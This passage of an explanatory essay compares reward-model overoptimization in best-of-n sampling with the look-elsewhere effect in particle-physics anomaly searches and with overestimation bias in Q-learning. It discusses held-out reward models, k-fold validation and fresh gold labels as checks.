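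HedgeTune is the method for choosing μ or n, and it does need gold labels. The developer collects proxy and gold rewards for a sample of responses and converts the proxy rewards to ranks. The algorithm then looks for the n at which the expected gold reward stops rising, by solving

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left side is the derivative of V(n). In the example with u¹² × (1 − u), the solution is √156, or about 12.5. The values n = 12 and n = 13 are equally good. HedgeTune can also tune the strength of soft best-of-n for a fixed n.

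Khalaf and colleagues justify searching for a single solution with a theorem that V(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward, but this claim is too broad. Suppose answers are right if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n then rises to 61 per cent at n = 3, falls to 5 per cent at n = 45, rises again to 63 per cent at n = 1,000 and approaches 100 per cent as n grows further. An algorithm that stops at the first solution would miss the later rise. The claim holds if Q has only one turning point, as *Whether or Where?* proves.

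One experiment used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and a proxy that reversed the order of the best ones. Even when the proxy reversed only the top 5 per cent, well-tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10 per cent higher on the gold measure than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was more pronounced when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and more common with less training data. Where it occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable strength reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n at its best n, then stayed nearly level as n grew. For some reward models, any amount of search did harm, and it was best to choose a response at random.

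### Judging the risk from scores alone

Gold labels are cheap for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but expensive when people have to judge them. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that needs no gold labels at selection time. It estimates the risk separately for each prompt from the pattern of the highest proxy rewards.

The method first scales the proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1. It takes the top K scores, where K is about √n, and calculates

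κ = average of ln[(1 − next score below the top K) / (1 − score)].

A large κ means that many scores lie close to the maximum. (Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but it is a different property from the heavy-tailed errors discussed above.) The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ over all prompts, and chooses a response with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) × score/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

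As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is linear, similar to inference-time pessimism. With λ = 0.1, a response with a score of 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.5 when α is close to 1, but only 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2. The method therefore favors high scores strongly when they are rare and less strongly when they are common.

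Hsu and colleagues tested three language models with four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Best-of-n often overoptimized, and its accuracy then declined, while pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached higher accuracy than pessimism without the decline seen in best-of-n, but in some combinations it did no better than the stronger of the two older methods. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses, or when the scores form several separate clusters.

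A more basic problem is that a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the top responses are good. Two reward models could produce the same set of scores, one with the best responses at the top and the other with the worst. Best-of-Tails would treat them identically, although a developer should search hard with the first and not at all with the second. This concern has some support in the PPE data, where the spread of the highest scores, another measure that uses no labels, identified the failures in only 35.5 per cent of comparisons, worse than guessing. This did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because the PPE scores have no fixed maximum from which to calculate κ.

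## Searches by neural network and the use of held-out data

In some physics searches, a neural network decides where to look, so physicists also have scores they cannot trust on their own. Many of them test the network's choice on data not used to train it. A developer can do something similar with a second reward model.

### A network that chooses the region

A bump search scans one coordinate, the mass, but a new particle might show up only as an excess of collisions with an unusual combination of several features. Nobody can list all the combinations in advance, so in anomaly detection, physicists train a classifier to distinguish real collisions in some mass range from a background template, a sample that represents ordinary processes. If the data contain a new particle, a good classifier gives its highest scores to the kinds of collision that are more common in the data than in the template.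 The physicists then count the collisions above a score threshold and compare the count with the number expected from the template.

The classifier also learns random clusters in the data, and slight overfitting of this kind is enough to create a large false excess. Suppose each sample has 120,000 collisions and the threshold keeps 1 per cent of the template, or 1,200. If overfitting raises the share of real collisions kept to 1.2 per cent, the excess is 240 collisions, or about 4.9 sigma.

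The trials factor of such a search is hard to calculate. Counting upcrossings requires a smooth curve with a known distribution, whereas training adjusts thousands of weights at once. The number of separate fluctuations a network can fit depends on how finely it distinguishes collisions. Grosso and colleagues point out that this resolution results from the architecture, the regularization and the course of training, so physicists cannot set it directly. Simulation can still give the trials factor in principle, but every simulated dataset needs its own trained network. A 5-sigma result takes about ten million trainings, or 19 years on one machine at a minute each.

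### All the data, half the data, or folds

*Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) compared three ways of using the data for training and testing. The first uses all the data for both. The second trains on one half and tests on the other. The third, k-fold cross-validation, splits the data into k parts (here five), trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until every part has been tested on, then adds up the counts.

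They began with 25,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, divided into 25 bins, and selected the bin with the largest relative excess. They then replaced the bins with a small neural network and with boosted decision trees, which add up many simple sequences of yes-or-no splits. Finally, they used samples of 120,000 simulated collisions, with four features per collision, and mixed a particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV into some of these datasets.

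| Use of the data | p-values when there is no signal | Classifier's ability to pick out a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on all of it | Far too small | Best |
| Train on half, test on half | Correct | Worst |
| Five folds | Correct or somewhat too small | In between |

With 25 bins, testing on the training data can make the p-value too small by a factor of up to 25, the Bonferroni factor, but the classifiers had no such limit. For the decision trees, and for the network when it was trained to the end, some p-values calculated on collisions without a signal were exactly 0, so Hein and colleagues could not fit a correction.

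Splitting the data avoids a trials factor but greatly reduces the significance of an excess. An excess of 5 sigma in the full data is only about 3.5 sigma in half of it, even if the classifier trained on the other half selects the right region. Applying a trials factor of 25 to the full data would leave 4.3 sigma. At this level, splitting reduces the significance as much as a trials factor of about 700 would, so a physicist who can calculate a smaller factor should use all the data.

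Early stopping, which halts training when performance on separate validation data stops improving, also reduces overfitting. In the two-dimensional test, it made the network's k-fold p-values correct. But on the simulated collisions, the network often missed the signal in its first passes through the data and sometimes detected it only around, for example, the 40th pass. Early stopping usually returned the network to its state after one of the first ten passes. It made little difference to the decision trees' p-values, probably because a tree's scores are themselves averages over the training data.

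Hein and colleagues conclude that a k-fold search with a small correction is a good compromise. They assumed a known background and looked at a single mass range, so a real search would have further errors and another trials factor for the scan over mass.

### Why folds are not independent

Physicists adopted k-fold searches partly because they seemed to remove the look-elsewhere effect without discarding data. Shyamsundar, Smith and Szewc (2025), in *Unaccounted-for look-elsewhere effect in k-fold cross adaptive anomaly searches*, argue that k-fold searches do not remove the effect. Each network is independent of the part of the data it is tested on, but that part also helped train the other networks, so the networks as a group are not independent of the data as a whole.

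Suppose, for example, that a search uses two folds and 25 bins, and that the excess in each bin is independent and normal. The search picks the fullest bin in each half of the data and takes the count for that bin from the other half. The two bins usually differ, and the combined count is unremarkable. In one case in 25 they are the same by chance. That bin is then the fullest in both halves, and its combined excess averages 2.8 sigma. Over all cases the excess averages zero, as it should, but excesses above 3 sigma occur about 9 times as often as their p-values imply, and those above 4 sigma about 19 times as often.

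Shyamsundar and colleagues simulated 100,000 searches without a signal, using five folds and 181 overlapping bins, and found p-values that were too small. An earlier study had reported no effect, but it used only 1,000 simulations, and even a correct search would give a p-value below 0.001 in about one of them. Shyamsundar and colleagues also compared the k-fold search with a version that used twice as much data, so that the training data were independent of all the test data. The number of folds that selected the same bin had the same distribution in both versions, so agreement between folds does not by itself inflate the significance. It does so only when the folds agree because of fluctuations that are then counted again.

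Six months later, Hein and colleagues published results that are a partial reply. They confirmed the effect for bins and decision trees and found that it grows with the number of folds, but their network with early stopping showed no effect in the two-dimensional test. Shyamsundar and colleagues had already warned that regularizing by adding noise during training only shifts the effect to smaller p-values. The two groups now seem to disagree little in practice. Hein (2026), in *Look-Everywhere Effects in Anomaly Detection*, calls k-fold searches the most sensitive option but says that their p-values need calibration, and lists the network's milder error as an open question.

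### Held-out data from the wrong place

Held-out data must also come from the same distribution as the data searched. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, turn a classifier's score into a p-value by ranking it among n background scores from neighbouring masses:

p = (1 + number of background scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

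Calculating p-values from reference scores outside the search range is valid for any distribution of scores if the background behaves the same way in both mass ranges. In the simulated collisions it did not, because the features that the classifier used varied with mass. Background collisions in the search range scored higher than those outside it, so the p-values corresponded to an excess of about 46 sigma even though there was no new particle. Reweighting the reference scores removed the excess.

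A developer would make the same mistake by assuming that a reward model's errors on held-out responses from the base policy also describe its errors on the optimized policy's responses.

### A second estimate in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the bias of a maximum long before language models. In Q-learning, which dates from 1989, an agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, meaning the total future reward with later rewards counting for less. After each step it moves its estimate towards

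reward + γ × highest estimated value in the next situation,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The highest estimate is too high on average, and the update passes this error back to earlier situations. With ten equally good actions and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, each maximum is 1.54 too high. If fresh errors of this size arose at every step and γ were 0.99, the overestimate would build up to 0.99 × 1.54/0.01, or about 152.

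This can happen even when the errors are not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) considers m equally good actions whose estimated values have errors that sum to zero. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is still too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions, that is a third of the root-mean-square error.

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of estimates trained on different experience, using one to select an action and the other to estimate its value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) likens this to cross-validation. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and every estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The higher of the two estimates averages 1.20. If a second, independent set of estimates evaluates the selected action, the average is 0.76. This underestimates the value of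 the best action, which Q-learning needs, but it equals the average true value of the selected action, because the first set picks the worse action 24 per cent of the time. The method is therefore unbiased for a developer who needs the value of the response they are about to use.

Scott Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD3 (2018) for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. It trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, as *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes. With independent normal errors, the lower estimate of a fixed action's value is 0.56 standard deviations too low on average. TD3 therefore works more like the minimum over an ensemble of reward models than like an unbiased second measurement.

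Both methods now serve mainly as a basis for others. Double DQN, the 2015 version of double Q-learning for neural networks, uses an older copy of the same network as its second estimator. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, note that the two remain correlated, so some overestimation persists. They trained two sets of estimates on separate batches of experience, which reduced the overestimation further and gave better results than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. The lower-of-two rule remains common in continuous control, where TD3 and a similar method, Soft Actor-Critic, use it. Language-model training mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and take no maximum over estimated action values. There, the policy mainly exploits errors in the reward model.

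### Choosing with one reward model and scoring with another

A developer can divide the human comparisons into two halves and train a reward model on each. The first model selects the best of n responses, and the second scores the winner. Each model's error then has a part that both models share, with variance s², and an independent part, with variance t², which comes from the particular comparisons in its half. If the true quality has variance σ² and everything is normal, the second model overestimates the winner by

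s² / √(σ² + s² + t²) × m(n).

This is the earlier formula for the overestimate with only the shared variance in the numerator. The table shows the average scores, relative to the mean of all responses, for n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and a total error variance of 1.

| Errors of the two models | First model's score | Second model's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
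| Half shared | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |
| All shared | 4.58 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The second model removes only the part of the overestimate due to independent errors. The drop between the two scores measures that part, but not the part due to errors the models share. If both models overrate long answers, for example, both will score a long answer too highly. Members of reward-model ensembles often share errors in this way.

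Splitting the comparisons also makes the choice slightly worse. In the half-shared case, a model trained on all of them might have an independent variance of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and its winner would then have an average gold reward of 2.45 instead of 2.29.

The developer can recover some of the lost precision by using folds. Each model selects a response, the other model scores it, and the developer averages the two scores. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) use the same idea at Netflix in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They choose the winning version of a product on all but one fold of an experiment's users and measure its benefit on the remaining fold. This removes the winner's curse but leaves a small downward bias, because the choice uses less data than the company's real decisions. Applying the method to 123 past experiments, they estimated that a new decision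 rule would raise total returns by 33 per cent. Folds are better suited to estimating these averages than to a particle search, because the dependence between folds distorts the frequency of large excesses but not the average.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports an experiment in which researchers trained policies with reward models fitted to one half of the comparisons, then rescored the responses with reward models fitted to the other half. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but the held-out score later fell below the training score. Larger reward models were more robust. The researchers warn that the test is inconclusive because both reward models may make the same errors, in which case the gap shows only part of the overestimate.

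### Using the second model repeatedly

The second model's independent errors average zero only if its scores do not influence the choice. In the half-shared case, suppose the developer draws 20 separate sets of 1,000 responses to a prompt. The first model picks a winner from each set, and the developer keeps the winner that the second model scores highest. That response has an average second-model score of about 5.3 but an average gold reward of about 2.9, so the overestimate rises from 1.15 to about 2.4.

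The response is better than before, since the second model adds information. But the second model's score is no longer a fair test, because the developer has now selected for its errors too. The same happens more gradually when a developer uses one held-out model to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep and which policy to release. A third model trained on a third part of the data would provide another independent score, but splitting the data further would make the models noisier, and the third model would still have the errors common to all of them.

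### Fresh gold labels

Both biases disappear if the developer obtains gold rewards for the selected responses after selecting them. These labels cannot have influenced the selection, and they measure quality directly, so errors shared by the reward models do not affect them. In the half-shared example, the winners' gold rewards vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Exact labels for 225 winners would give their average gold reward with a standard error of 0.05. If each label had an independent error of standard deviation 1, the developer would need about 625 labels for the same standard error.

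These labels must be gold-standard, because ordinary human ratings would repeat the shared error if raters also prefer long answers regardless of quality. The main obstacle is cost, which is why the 2022 researchers tested their policies with a second reward model as well as with human raters.

In physics, Grosso and colleagues similarly recommend that a learned search flag anomalies above a global significance of 3 sigma and that a separate analysis of fresh data then test each one at 5 sigma. Fresh data do not improve the first selection, however. Hein and colleagues note that adding regions where no signal could appear makes the first search more likely to select a fluctuation, in which case the second analysis tests the wrong region. Likewise, gold labels for a best-of-n winner can show that it is poor without identifying a better response.

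The developer can add the new labels to the reward model's training data to improve later choices. The 2022 study compared two policies whose reward models had each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model used only comparisons from the original dataset. Human raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the other, for which two-thirds of the comparisons involved responses that had been selected using a reward model or written by a policy trained with one. Once a reward model has trained on such labels, they are no longer held out, and the developer needs new ones to check the next policy.
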